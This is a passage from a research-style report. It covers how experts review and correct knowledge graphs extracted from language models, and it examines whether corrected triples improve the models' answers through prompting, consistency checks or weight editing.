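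Queries can also find missing statements. If the graph lists Anna as Ben's spouse, it should also list Ben as Anna's. Hu and colleagues found that most of the spouse statements in GPT-4.1's graph go in only one direction, though some of the reverse statements may be missing only because the crawl ended early.

The website for GPTKB v1.5 also has a page that shows two models' triples side by side and flags whether an automatic web check found each triple correct. The page covers five models and 100 subjects. For Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the GPT model produced 40 triples and the Llama model produced 14, and both gave a wrong birth date.

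### What the GPTKB 2.0 website shows

In GPTKB 2.0, each entity has a page with its identifier, description, other names and triples. Users can search for an entity by name or follow links from another page. They can also see the paths that connect a fact to Vannevar Bush, the entity from which the crawl started.

The most unusual feature is the record of merges. On the page for New York City, a user can click on "The Big Apple" and open the prompt that led to the merge, including the candidates the model chose from and the triple that contained the name. On the page for Hyde Park in London, a button shows the other places called Hyde Park that the model rejected. An expert who suspects that the graph has merged two enzymes can therefore find the step where this happened and check whether a vague description caused the error.

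Users who don't know SPARQL can ask questions in plain English. For "What is Budapest known for?", a program called GRASP finds the entry for Budapest and the relation "notableFor", then writes a SPARQL query and runs it. The website shows each step, and users can edit the query. Another program, LELA, links names in a user's own text to entries in the graph. It uses context to distinguish Mercury the planet from Mercury the Roman god.

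Seeing the query helps experts catch misunderstood questions, which can produce convincing wrong answers. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a user who asks who wrote "graphclust". The model searches for a publication with that name and gets no results. Its plain-language explanation of the query reveals the mistake, and the user replies that graphclust is a software package. The model then corrects the query, which returns the name Tabea Rebafka. Without the explanation, the user might have concluded that the graph didn't list an author. The tool in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) has an "Explain" button for the same purpose.

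GPTKB 2.0 does not appear to let users edit the graph. Hu and colleagues describe no way to correct a triple, separate two merged entities or leave a comment, and their description of v1.5 doesn't mention one either. The controls that Giordano and colleagues describe for GPTKB Studio steer a crawl rather than change its triples. The lack of editing tools makes sense for a graph meant to describe GPT-5.1, but an expert who wants a corrected graph has to download GPTKB 2.0 and edit a copy with other software.

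### Making and recording a correction

In a recent example from fusion research, experts edit a graph of data about reactor materials. Radiation knocks atoms out of place in these materials, and physicists who simulate the damage need numbers scattered across many papers. In *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026) present eolas, a program that uses a language model to collect these numbers in a graph. They estimate that an expert needs 30 to 90 minutes to extract the data from one article, while eolas takes a few minutes.

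Experts see the graph as a table next to the source text and can filter it by material or type of defect. A row might list the energy a vacancy, the gap left by a missing atom, needs to move through iron (0.65 electronvolts) and the method used to calculate it. Keeping these details together helps because the number means little without the method.

The team built a separate web tool for editing. Five domain experts and three researchers used it to change, add and delete values or whole rows in graphs from 111 passages. They found that the schema could not express some facts without ambiguity, so the team revised it and corrected the tables again. Sbodio and colleagues report that correcting drafts was more efficient than filling in tables from scratch, but they don't give timings. Experts would still have plenty to correct, because even the best of the team's 168 later set-ups came within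 10% of the largest possible difference from the experts' version for only 45.9% of passages.

A similar tool could work for a graph extracted from a model's weights. Suppose a literature check flags (aspirin, inhibits, thromboxane synthase). The expert should see the extraction record, passages for and against the triple, and the graph's other statements about aspirin. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) has a convenient way to show evidence: selecting a statement highlights its supporting text, and selecting the text highlights the statement. The expert then has four options:

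- Accept the triple.
- Reject it and supply a replacement if there is one, here (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1).
- Qualify it, for example by limiting (aspirin, prevents, heart attack) to people who have already had one.
- Add a statement that the model left out, with a label that names the expert as its source. Without this label, readers would assume that the model had stated it.

The graph also needs a log of who changed what and why. *Reflexive Composition* (Mehta, 2025), a doctoral thesis about using language models and knowledge graphs to improve each other, describes a system that records each reviewer's action, the program's recommendation, any conflict between the two, and the time. In one example, early news reports about the shooting at a Donald Trump rally in July 2024 lead to a triple stating that he died. The triple contradicts a press release from the US Department of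 Justice, so the program sends it to a reviewer, who replaces it with a triple about an ear injury and cites the press release. The system also suppresses rejected triples, which should keep the same mistake from returning in the next update.

Reviewers need a rule for disagreements too. In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025), one expert judged each triple from a computer science graph and asked a second when in doubt. If the two still disagreed after a discussion, a third expert joined them and the majority decided. This saves work, but it can't catch a mistake the first expert makes confidently.

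Voting doesn't suit every disagreement. For example, the computer science graph contains the triple (support vector machine, outperforms, decision tree). Which of these two machine learning methods does better depends on the data, so experts should add the conditions under which the triple holds or mark it as disputed.

### Dividing the work between people and models

Mehta divides review into four levels. Data engineers handle formatting errors, though programs catch about 95% of these. Knowledge architects deal with structural problems, such as a person with two birth dates. Domain experts check whether statements are true, and other specialists check whether the statements fit their context, such as the order of events. Structural checks and schema decisions took up 37% of the experts' time in Mehta's figures, and a domain expert such as a pharmacologist could leave much of that work to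 someone else.

Tsaneva and colleagues tested how far models can take over the checking. Their graph has 41 million statements that a program extracted from 6.7 million computer science papers. Two existing filters remove suspicious triples: a classifier trained on triples that occur in many papers, and a schema check. The team tried nine ways of adding people, models or both to these filters.

The main test used 3,600 triples, including some that the filters had rejected and some that the team had made up by swapping subjects or objects. Three senior researchers had already judged them all, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. To simulate a human reviewer, the team picked one of these three judgements at random. This favours the human reviewer, whose vote had helped decide the correct answer. The team therefore ran a second test, giving 600 of the triples to four PhD researchers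 who had not been involved before. They could look up the source papers, and they reviewed 333 triples within a week.

The table shows five of the set-ups. Here, precision is the share of accepted triples that are true, and recall is the share of true triples that the process accepts.

| Set-up | Main test: precision / recall / F1 | Human checks | Second test: precision / recall / F1 | Human checks |
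|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filters only | 75% / 79% / 77% | 0 | 73% / 77% / 75% | 0 |
| People check everything that passes the filters | 93% / 71% / 81% | 1,800 | 81% / 42% / 56% | 300 |
| GPT-4o checks everything that passes the filters | 87% / 62% / 72% | 0 | 85% / 59% / 70% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecks uncertain triples, and people decide when it disagrees with the filters | 78% / 86% / 82% | 444 | 75% / 83% / 79% | 75 |
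| Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecks uncertain triples and decides alone | 74% / 87% / 80% | 0 | 74% / 85% / 79% | 0 |

In the main test, GPT-4o raised precision by 12 percentage points but lowered F1 by 5 because it rejected many true triples. Combining Claude with people raised F1 by 5 points, and people checked only 12% of the triples. Tsaneva and colleagues conclude that such hybrids offer the best balance.

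The last two rows suggest that people contributed little to this gain. When Claude decided alone, F1 was only 2 points lower in the main test and no lower in the second. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, human decisions added 3 to 4 points in the main test and at most 1 in the second. Most of the improvement came from letting a model restore true triples that the classifier had rejected.

The PhD researchers did much worse than the simulated reviewer. They rejected almost half of the true triples that had passed the filters, which cut recall from 77% to 42%. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest this was because the PhD researchers had less expertise than the senior researchers. Unclear triples may also have contributed. For example, it is hard to tell whether (information integration, acquires, patient address) is true.

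These results may not hold for a graph extracted from a model's weights. The hybrid works because the filters and the model make different mistakes, but a model that checks its own statements will probably repeat its mistakes. A different model should therefore do the checking, ideally with access to the literature. Newer models may also do better than the three 2024 models in this study.

### How many hours a review takes

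According to Mehta, experienced reviewers check the truth of about 28 triples an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 357 hours to check 10,000 triples, or nine weeks of full-time work. Checking all 38.4 million triples in GPTKB 2.0 would take about 1.4 million hours. New reviewers work at only 60% of the experienced pace in their first week.

The pace is uncertain. Mehta also gives a median of 35 seconds per decision. If every decision took that long, 10,000 triples would take only about 97 hours. The lower hourly figure may include breaks and harder cases. Reviewers may also be slower with a graph extracted from weights, because its triples don't come with a source passage.

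The table applies the pace of 28 an hour to several ways of reviewing 10,000 triples:

| Method | Human checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two people check every triple | 20,000 | 714 |
| One person checks every triple | 10,000 | 357 |
| A program sorts by confidence, with people checking the same share as in Mehta's tests | 2,857 | 102 |
| People settle disagreements between filters and Claude, as in the main test by Tsaneva and colleagues | 1,233 | 44 |
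| People check a random sample to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points | 385 | 14 |

Mehta's program scores each triple for confidence. It accepts those above 0.85, sends those between 0.6 and 0.85 for a quick review with a suggested answer, and sends the rest for a detailed review. In tests on 145 documents, people reviewed 360 of 1,260 triples. Mehta estimates that this kind of sorting cuts expert time from 3.2 hours to 0.8 hours per 100 triples. In the thesis, Mehta also estimates a 70% saving in manual work, but bases this on informal comparisons in student projects and calls it indicative rather than definitive.

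Ranking triples by doubt helps only if the doubt scores are accurate. A model may be very confident in a false statement, such as a common misconception, and that statement then enters the graph without review. A small random sample of the accepted triples is therefore worth checking too.

The figure of 385 for a random sample comes from the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, assuming the worst case of 50% accuracy:

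*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

An even smaller sample may be enough if experts only need to decide whether a batch is good enough to use. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method for accepting or rejecting a whole batch without estimating its exact error rate. It can halve the sample size with the same statistical guarantees.

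Reviewers can also save time by checking related triples together, because they only have to read up on the subject once. In Mehta's figures, grouping reduced the time per triple from 45 seconds to 12. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) tested a related idea in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, using 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. They grouped links by term and checked up to five from each selected group. Reviewing 2,749 links gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5%, with a margin of error just under 5 points.

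Martinelli and colleagues calculate that their method takes about 29% less time than checking the same number of random links. But by the formula above, 385 random links would have been enough for a 5-point margin, so grouping did not save time overall in this case. Grouping is more useful for making corrections, because a reviewer who finds a wrong link can correct every occurrence of the term at once.

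A program can also draw conclusions from triples that people have already checked. For example, if a reviewer confirms that Dresden is the capital of Saxony, the program can infer that Dresden is in Saxony. *KGEval* (2016) describes a system that does this and then chooses the next triple to send to a reviewer. The method works best in a graph with many logical connections between its statements.

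### Plausible errors that reviewers approve

All of these estimates assume that reviewers notice errors. The second test by Tsaneva and colleagues suggests that they often don't. The senior researchers rejected as false 19% of the triples that had passed both the filters and the PhD researchers. Some of these disagreements may be matters of opinion rather than mistakes.

Mehta reports a lower figure, finding that 7.7% of accepted triples were wrong when checked against separate expert judgements. At that rate, 10,000 accepted triples would include 770 errors. The thesis doesn't separate the reviewers' mistakes from the program's.

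Another set of numbers in the thesis raises the question of how critical the reviewers were. The program accepted 760 triples by itself and sent 360 to people, and the final graphs contained 1,110. Reviewers can therefore have rejected at most 10 of the 360, even though these were supposed to be the doubtful cases. Either the program sent them many good triples or they approved too readily. High agreement between reviewers doesn't settle this, because two people can fall for the same plausible error. (Mehta gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for factual judgements.)

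Suggested answers may make the problem worse. *ExtracTable* (John, Ghanmi and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that extracts data from papers into an editable table and marks missing values in red. Nine users rated it highly. They took an average of 25 minutes to produce a comparison of papers, and remembered spending between four hours and two weeks on earlier ones. But the new comparisons covered 5 papers on average instead of 11, and some users worried about relying too much on the tool's suggestions. Most of the papers weren't in the earlier comparisons, so the team couldn't properly assess the accuracy of the extracted data, and the study doesn't show how many errors users missed.

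A project can measure how often reviewers miss errors by mixing known errors into the queue. These errors should be plausible, like (aspirin, inhibits, thromboxane synthase), and reviewers shouldn't know which triples are planted. If reviewers approve 10 out of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real errors of that kind. At 28 triples an hour, checking the 50 extra triples adds less than two hours to the review.

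## Whether a corrected graph makes the model's answers more reliable

Correcting a graph does not change the weights of the model it came from. If an expert replaces (aspirin, inhibits, thromboxane synthase) with (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1), the model will probably still give the same wrong answer when asked. To apply the correction to the model's answers, developers can put the corrected triple in the prompt, check the answers against the graph before users see them, or change the weights.

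### Putting corrected triples in the prompt

Supplying triples with the question is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. For the question "How does aspirin prevent blood clots?", it works like this:

1. A program picks out the things that the question mentions and finds their entries in the graph.
2. It collects the triples around those entries, often following two or three links.
3. It writes the triples out as text and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction on how to use them.
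4. The model answers.

A correction takes effect immediately and is easy to undo. But it only helps if the program finds the corrected triple and not an uncorrected duplicate.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested which parts of this process matter. The test used 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, usually with 50 triples each, and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most important factor was whether the prompt contained the answer path, the chain of triples that leads to the answer. For the aspirin question, the chain runs from aspirin through cyclooxygenase-1 and thromboxane to clotting. When Canedo kept the chain but replaced all the other triples with ones about unrelated things, F1 changed by only 0.003. (F1 here measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.)

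Removing the chain was disastrous. Canedo gave the models the triples for a different question, under two instructions:

| Triples in the prompt | F1, "use only the provided facts" | F1, own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Those for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because the instructions also specified different answer formats and the scoring is sensitive to format. The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, with an instruction to answer as well as possible.

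The models followed the strict instruction even when they had no facts to use, so they failed on questions they could have answered from memory. That instruction therefore suits a graph that covers its field well. The looser instruction works better when the graph has gaps, but it lets the model fall back on the belief that the expert corrected.

According to Canedo, the models' output did not indicate that the triples were about something else. Under the looser instruction, the models still got some answers right, but almost only on questions they could already answer without a graph, where F1 was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest. In a specialised field, a model has little knowledge of its own to use when the program retrieves the wrong triples.

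Canedo's wrong triples were irrelevant, whereas a correction contradicts what the model learned in training. Models don't resolve such conflicts consistently. Canedo cites one study in which retrieved text overrode the model's own knowledge about 60% of the time, and another in which models kept to their memorised answers about popular subjects more than 80% of the time. Models may therefore be least likely to adopt corrections to widespread misconceptions about familiar drugs.

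*FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that when the supplied text conflicts with a model's own knowledge, the model either ignores the text or mixes the two inconsistently. It also warns that forcing a model to follow the text makes it more likely to misread it. It proposes finding the specific facts in conflict and having the model reason about them before it answers. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) looks for the same conflicts by extracting triples from the retrieved text and using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer, to pick out those that challenge a mistaken belief. A corrected graph has an advantage over both methods because the log of corrections already shows where the model and the expert disagree. The prompt could mark those triples as corrections, although it would take an experiment to find out whether that helps.

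Developers can avoid the conflict by taking answers directly from the graph database. In the tool by Pusch and colleagues, the model only writes the query, and the user sees what the graph returns, so the model can't override a corrected triple. They add that pasting triples into a prompt as a list makes the model reconstruct links that were explicit in the graph. But the model can still write a wrong query, and a query can't answer a question that needs information the graph doesn't contain.

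### Triples compared with ordinary text

An expert could correct the model's answers by putting the same evidence in the prompt as a passage from a paper instead of a triple, which would make the graph unnecessary for this purpose.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms on three standard question sets. GPT-4o-mini turned the source documents into a graph, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered the questions. Most questions in Natural Questions need a single fact, while the other two sets require combining several facts.

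| What the model received | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8% | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3% | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Text passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Triples alone did far worse than text. Much of the difference probably comes from gaps in the graph, because about a third of the answers did not appear in it. This fits Canedo's finding that the harm comes from missing answer paths. A graph extracted from a model's weights is likely to have similar gaps, since the best model in Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark produced only 35% of the reference facts.

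A graph works better as an index for finding passages, as the last row shows. It beat ordinary text retrieval on both collections whose questions need several facts, though only by about three points. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) similarly describes plain retrieval as suited to isolated facts and graphs as suited to questions about how things are connected.

Graphs also tend to bring in more irrelevant material. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that two graph methods scored between 37% and 55% for the relevance of what they retrieved, compared with 63% for plain text retrieval. For example, a question about the effects of climate change might retrieve passages on economic policy because of a weak link in the graph. Canedo's results suggest that irrelevant material does little harm as long as the answer is retrieved too, but that test used short triples rather than whole passages.

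The largest recent test in science gives a more favourable picture. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Knowledge Model*, had a language model turn papers from most scientific fields into graphs that show how each conclusion follows from its evidence. The nodes are 1.4 billion full claims rather than single terms, so they avoid some of the losses of bare triples. GPT-5.4 then answered three sets of questions with different sources of help:

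| Help for GPT-5.4 | Chemistry (ChemBench) | Biomedicine (PubMedQA) | College-level science problems (SciBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Web search | 70.9% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| Commercial search service | 72.8% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Graphs of claims | 74.1% | 81.4% | 90.9% |

Web search alone provided most of the gain. The graphs added at most four points, and in biomedicine they led to only two more correct answers out of 500 than web search alone.

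Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write long answers from the same ten papers, with and without the graphs of the top three, which comes close to holding the evidence fixed. With the graphs, its citations scored about five points higher on a combined measure of precision and recall. The graphs may have helped by making the arguments explicit, but they also gave GPT-4o more to read. A fairer control would have added the same amount of ordinary text in place of the graphs.

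### Whether a more accurate graph gives better answers

All of these tests compare having a graph with not having one. For corrections, the more relevant comparison is between a graph with many errors and one with fewer. Belova and colleagues provide one in their study of GraphMERT, the small model that extracts medical graphs from abstracts. Qwen3-14B answered 69 questions related to diabetes, three times each, with triples from one of three graphs:

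| Graph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Built by Qwen3-32B from the abstracts | 50.2% |
| Expert-made triples from UMLS | 53.1% |
| Built by GraphMERT from the abstracts and the UMLS triples | 59.4% |

The model answered more questions correctly with the graph whose triples were more accurate, but the lead of 9.2 points amounts to only about six questions. The lead also depends on two settings, which control how closely triples must match the text GraphMERT learns from and the text it extracts them from. Across the combinations the team tried, GraphMERT's graph ranged from 3.4 points behind the Qwen3-32B graph to 9.2 points ahead. The team chose the best combination using these same questions, which tends to exaggerate the lead. The Qwen3-32B graph's score also varied, from 50.2% to 58.0%, depending on which relations the team kept.

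On three more general medical question sets, filtered for relevant questions, GraphMERT led by 1.7 to 3.7 points. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't separate the graph's contribution from the answering model's existing knowledge. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from cleaner triples, but they don't establish its size. No expert corrected either graph, so the errors behind the accuracy gap may differ in kind from those an expert would fix.

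### Comparing the answer with the graph

A program can also check the model's answer against the graph after the model responds. It splits the answer into triples, looks each one up, and sends any contradictions back to the model or to a person. FAITH splits medical answers into triples and looks them up in UMLS, but it produces a score rather than a revised answer.

Contradictions are hard to spot because an answer can differ from the graph and still be true. Suppose the graph contains (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1), and the model answers that aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase-2. Both are true, so a program that treats every different object as an error would spoil a correct answer. The graph therefore needs to record which relations allow only one object, such as date of birth. Keeping the triples that experts rejected also helps, because a match with one is a clear sign of a mistake.

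Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built *BeliefBank*, an early system of this kind. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also supplied 2,612 rules, for example that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

A program called a constraint solver then looked for the set of true and false labels with the lowest cost:

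cost = λ × (total confidence of the answers it flips) + (total weight of the rules it leaves broken)

The number λ sets how much weight the model's confidence gets relative to the rules. Suppose λ is 1, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to "a poodle is a dog" and 0.6 to "a poodle has no tail". The rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Flipping the first answer has a penalty of 0.9, and flipping the second has a penalty of 0.6. The solver minimizes the penalty, so it flips the second answer to "a poodle has a tail".

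The second part of the system added stored answers to later prompts, choosing the three that would conflict most with a wrong reply. Macaw wrongly answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but it answered no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5% | 81.0% |
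| With the constraint solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6% | about 95% |

Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the stored answers obey, so a solver that enforces the rules is bound to raise it. The gain in F1 is more interesting, but the test also favours the solver on this measure, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the rules the solver enforces.

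The gain from reminding Macaw of its earlier answers is in some ways more surprising, because those answers came from Macaw itself. Kassner and colleagues suggest that the reminders drew its attention to the relevant facts. If this holds for current models, even an uncorrected graph could improve the answers of the model it came from. But reminders can also spread mistakes. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that answer led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

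The solver also makes mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linking such traits to being a cat together outweighed the correct answer.

Macaw's errors were also unusually easy to catch. It answered yes to nearly all the true statements and to many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Rules about which statements can't both be true work well against such errors. But the false claim that aspirin inhibits thromboxane synthase breaks no general rule, because drugs commonly inhibit enzymes. To fix errors like this, someone has to supply the correct fact.

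Kassner and colleagues briefly tried that as well. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong answers stored so far, six on average, and the system then continued with the solver. At the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrected answers alone could explain. The corrections therefore improved other answers, but only through the rules, because this version of the system did not show Macaw the stored answers. In a scientific graph without such rules, a correction would change only the entry that the expert corrected.

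Writing 2,612 rules about animals is feasible, but a field like pharmacology would need many more, with many exceptions. Kassner and colleagues suggest asking the model for the rules too, but note that this would add errors.

### Changing the weights

Knowledge editing changes the model itself, so that it outputs the corrected fact even when the prompt doesn't include it. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Later methods have built on ROME, but it is still the clearest example of the idea.

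Researchers first locate the fact inside the model. They give the model an unfinished sentence such as "Aspirin inhibits" and scramble the numbers that represent aspirin, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they restore the original numbers at a single point inside the model, and repeat this at other points. The points where this brings the answer back matter most for recalling the fact.

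The second step is to edit a block of weights there. ROME treats this block, a matrix *W*, as a memory that takes in one list of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value. The key *k*\* stands for the subject, here aspirin. The researchers search for a value *v*\* that makes the model state the new fact. Then they change *W* so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

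*W*new = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by *k*\* shows why the edit works, because the fraction cancels and leaves *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which is *v*\*.

The formula also shows how the edit can affect other subjects. The output for any other key *k* changes in proportion to (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, which measures how much *k* overlaps with aspirin's key, *k*\*. A subject whose key has no overlap with aspirin's is unaffected, but a closely related drug may have a similar key, so that some of the edit carries over to it.

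### Editing rare biomedical facts

*Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) tested ROME and other editing methods on the kind of fact a scientific graph would contain. It took about 100,000 triples from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, and counted how many PubMed documents mention both the subject and the object of each triple. Triples with fewer than ten such documents were classed as long-tail. The models were small by current standards and included BioMedLM, which was trained on PubMed.

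The results for the long-tail triples were as follows:

| Method | States the new fact | Still states it when the question is reworded | Unrelated answers that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEND, which trains a second network to compute the change | 91.3% | 46.8% | 89.6% |
| IKE, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |

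After a ROME edit, the model nearly always gives the corrected answer to the question used for the edit. When the question is reworded, almost a third of the edits fail. ROME also changes about one in six unrelated answers. The other methods change fewer unrelated answers but fail on more than half of the reworded questions. A pharmacologist who tested a correction only with the original wording would greatly overestimate how well it had worked.

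ROME's edits worked almost as well on rare facts as on common ones. For facts that appear in at least 1,000 documents, ROME succeeded on 72.5% of the reworded questions, four points more than for long-tail facts. In a separate test of recall, BioMedLM's accuracy on long-tail facts was 23% lower than on the most common ones before editing and 16% lower afterwards, both in relative terms.

Yi and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to relations with several correct objects, which made up 90.4% of the long-tail triples. High blood pressure, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. An edit that makes the model more likely to give one object does not train it to treat that object as one of several. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, which is based on one particular object and may not count another correct one.

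### Facts that should change together

Correcting one fact should often change a model's answers to related questions. If a model names the wrong enzyme as the one a drug inhibits, correcting that should also change its answers about which enzyme products the drug affects and which side effects to expect. Edits to the weights usually don't change the related answers. After an edit that made Joe Biden the US president, a model might still name Melania Trump as First Lady.

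A graph can help because it lists the neighbouring facts. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, present a prototype that edits a graph and a model together:

1. A small language model turns the user's sentence into a triple.
2. The program checks whether the graph already has a different object for the same subject and relation. If an earlier edit put it there, the program first subtracts that edit from the weights.
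3. It adds the reverse statement where there is one. If Anna's husband is Ben, then Ben's wife is Anna.
4. It collects related triples from the graph, eight in the main test, including some that follow by logical rules.
5. It writes the results into both the graph and the model, and stores the change to the weights so that it can undo the edit later.

The team tested this by editing false facts about American politicians into GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They used false facts so that the model could not have learned them in training.

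| Method | Edited fact | Reverse of the fact | Fact one step further on | Unrelated answers that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 98.2% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 58.1% | 40.2% | 99.7% |
| OneEdit, using MEMIT | 99.5% | 95.7% | 71.3% | 94.7% |

OneEdit did much better on related facts, mainly because it wrote many of them into the model directly. The test was built from the same graph that supplied these extra triples. The result therefore shows that a graph is a good source of further edits, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason from a corrected fact. OneEdit can't add a consequence that the graph doesn't contain. Some of the paper's averages also don't match the scores they summarise, so small differences in the table should be given little weight.

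Editing the same fact twice caused the worst side effects. With ROME, the share of GPT-J's answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same fell from 98.2% after one edit to 4.0% after two. For the newer Qwen2-7B, 64.1% stayed the same after two edits. OneEdit removes the first edit before making the second, and with it 98.9% of GPT-J's unrelated answers stayed the same. Experts change their minds and disagree with each other, so a system for correcting models needs a way to undo earlier edits.

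Editing a model also requires access to its weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1, the models behind the two latest GPTKB graphs. People outside OpenAI who correct these graphs can use the corrections only in prompts or checks. Even with an open model, an edit that changes one in six unrelated answers would leave parts of the graph out of date, and someone would have to extract the graph again.

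### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies extracts a graph from a model, has experts correct it, and then measures whether the same model answers better with the corrections than with the same evidence as ordinary text. The brief trial in *BeliefBank* comes closest, but it involved about six corrections and simple facts about animals and plants. Mehta reports a 28.7% reduction in hallucinations from a process that combines extraction, expert review and retrieval. But those graphs came from documents, and the figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the experts' corrections contributed.

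The experiment would compare the same model, on the same questions, in five conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|
| A | nothing |
| B | triples from the uncorrected graph |
| C | triples from the corrected graph |
| D | the content of the corrected triples, written as ordinary sentences |
| E | the passages from papers that the experts relied on |

The difference between B and C measures the benefit of the corrections. Comparing C with D shows whether the triple form helps or hurts, and comparing C with E shows whether the graph is worth building when the papers are available. Condition B also tests whether a model benefits from seeing its own statements again, as Macaw did.

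The instruction has to be the same in every condition. In an earlier version of his study, Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts when they had triples, but let them answer from memory when they had none. Triples then seemed to make answers worse on questions that needed three or more links. With the same strict instruction in both conditions, triples raised F1 by 0.27 on questions that needed three links, and Canedo retracted the original finding.

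People who have not seen the graph should write the questions. Some questions should test the corrected facts, both directly and in different words, and others should test the consequences of those facts. A third group should cover facts that the model already had right, because a correction that introduces errors there may do more harm than good. The experimenters could also put the same questions to edited versions of an open model, as a further condition.

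The number of questions matters too. Suppose corrections raise the share of right answers from 60% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for two separate groups gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

Asking the same questions in each condition usually reduces the number of questions needed, but 69 would probably still be too few. If a fifth of the triples are wrong, experts would have to check about 1,800 triples to find 353 errors. At Mehta's pace of 28 an hour, this would take about 64 hours, plus the time to write the questions and find the passages.

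## Whether the graph shows what the model knows

An expert who finds a false triple in an extracted graph can tell that the model stated it at least once. That doesn't establish that the model would repeat the mistake to a doctor, or rely on it when choosing a drug. Three claims about a model and a fact are easy to confuse:

- The model states the fact if it gives it in reply to a particular prompt.
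- It holds the fact if the information is in its weights, so that another prompt or a measurement inside the network can bring it out.
- It uses the fact if the fact affects other answers or actions that depend on it.

A crawl directly records only what a model states. A model could list aspirin's permanent effect on platelets but fail to use that fact, for example by suggesting ibuprofen as a substitute for preventing clots.

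Confusing what a model states with what it knows can reverse a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women, and it answered men. They counted this as false because the graph from GPT-4.1 describes 196,000 subjects as female and 168,000 as male. But ChatGPT may well have been right. The graph gives a gender for only about 22% of people, and among politicians with a stated gender, women outnumber men three to one. The model probably mentions gender mostly when it seems notable, as with the first woman in a parliament. Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the older graph from GPT-4o-mini, which had almost twice as many "female" as "male" entries even though 47% of first names were male and 37% female.

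### What other ways of asking bring out

Hu and colleagues call their graph a lower bound because a better prompt might have drawn out more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much more a model can hold. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

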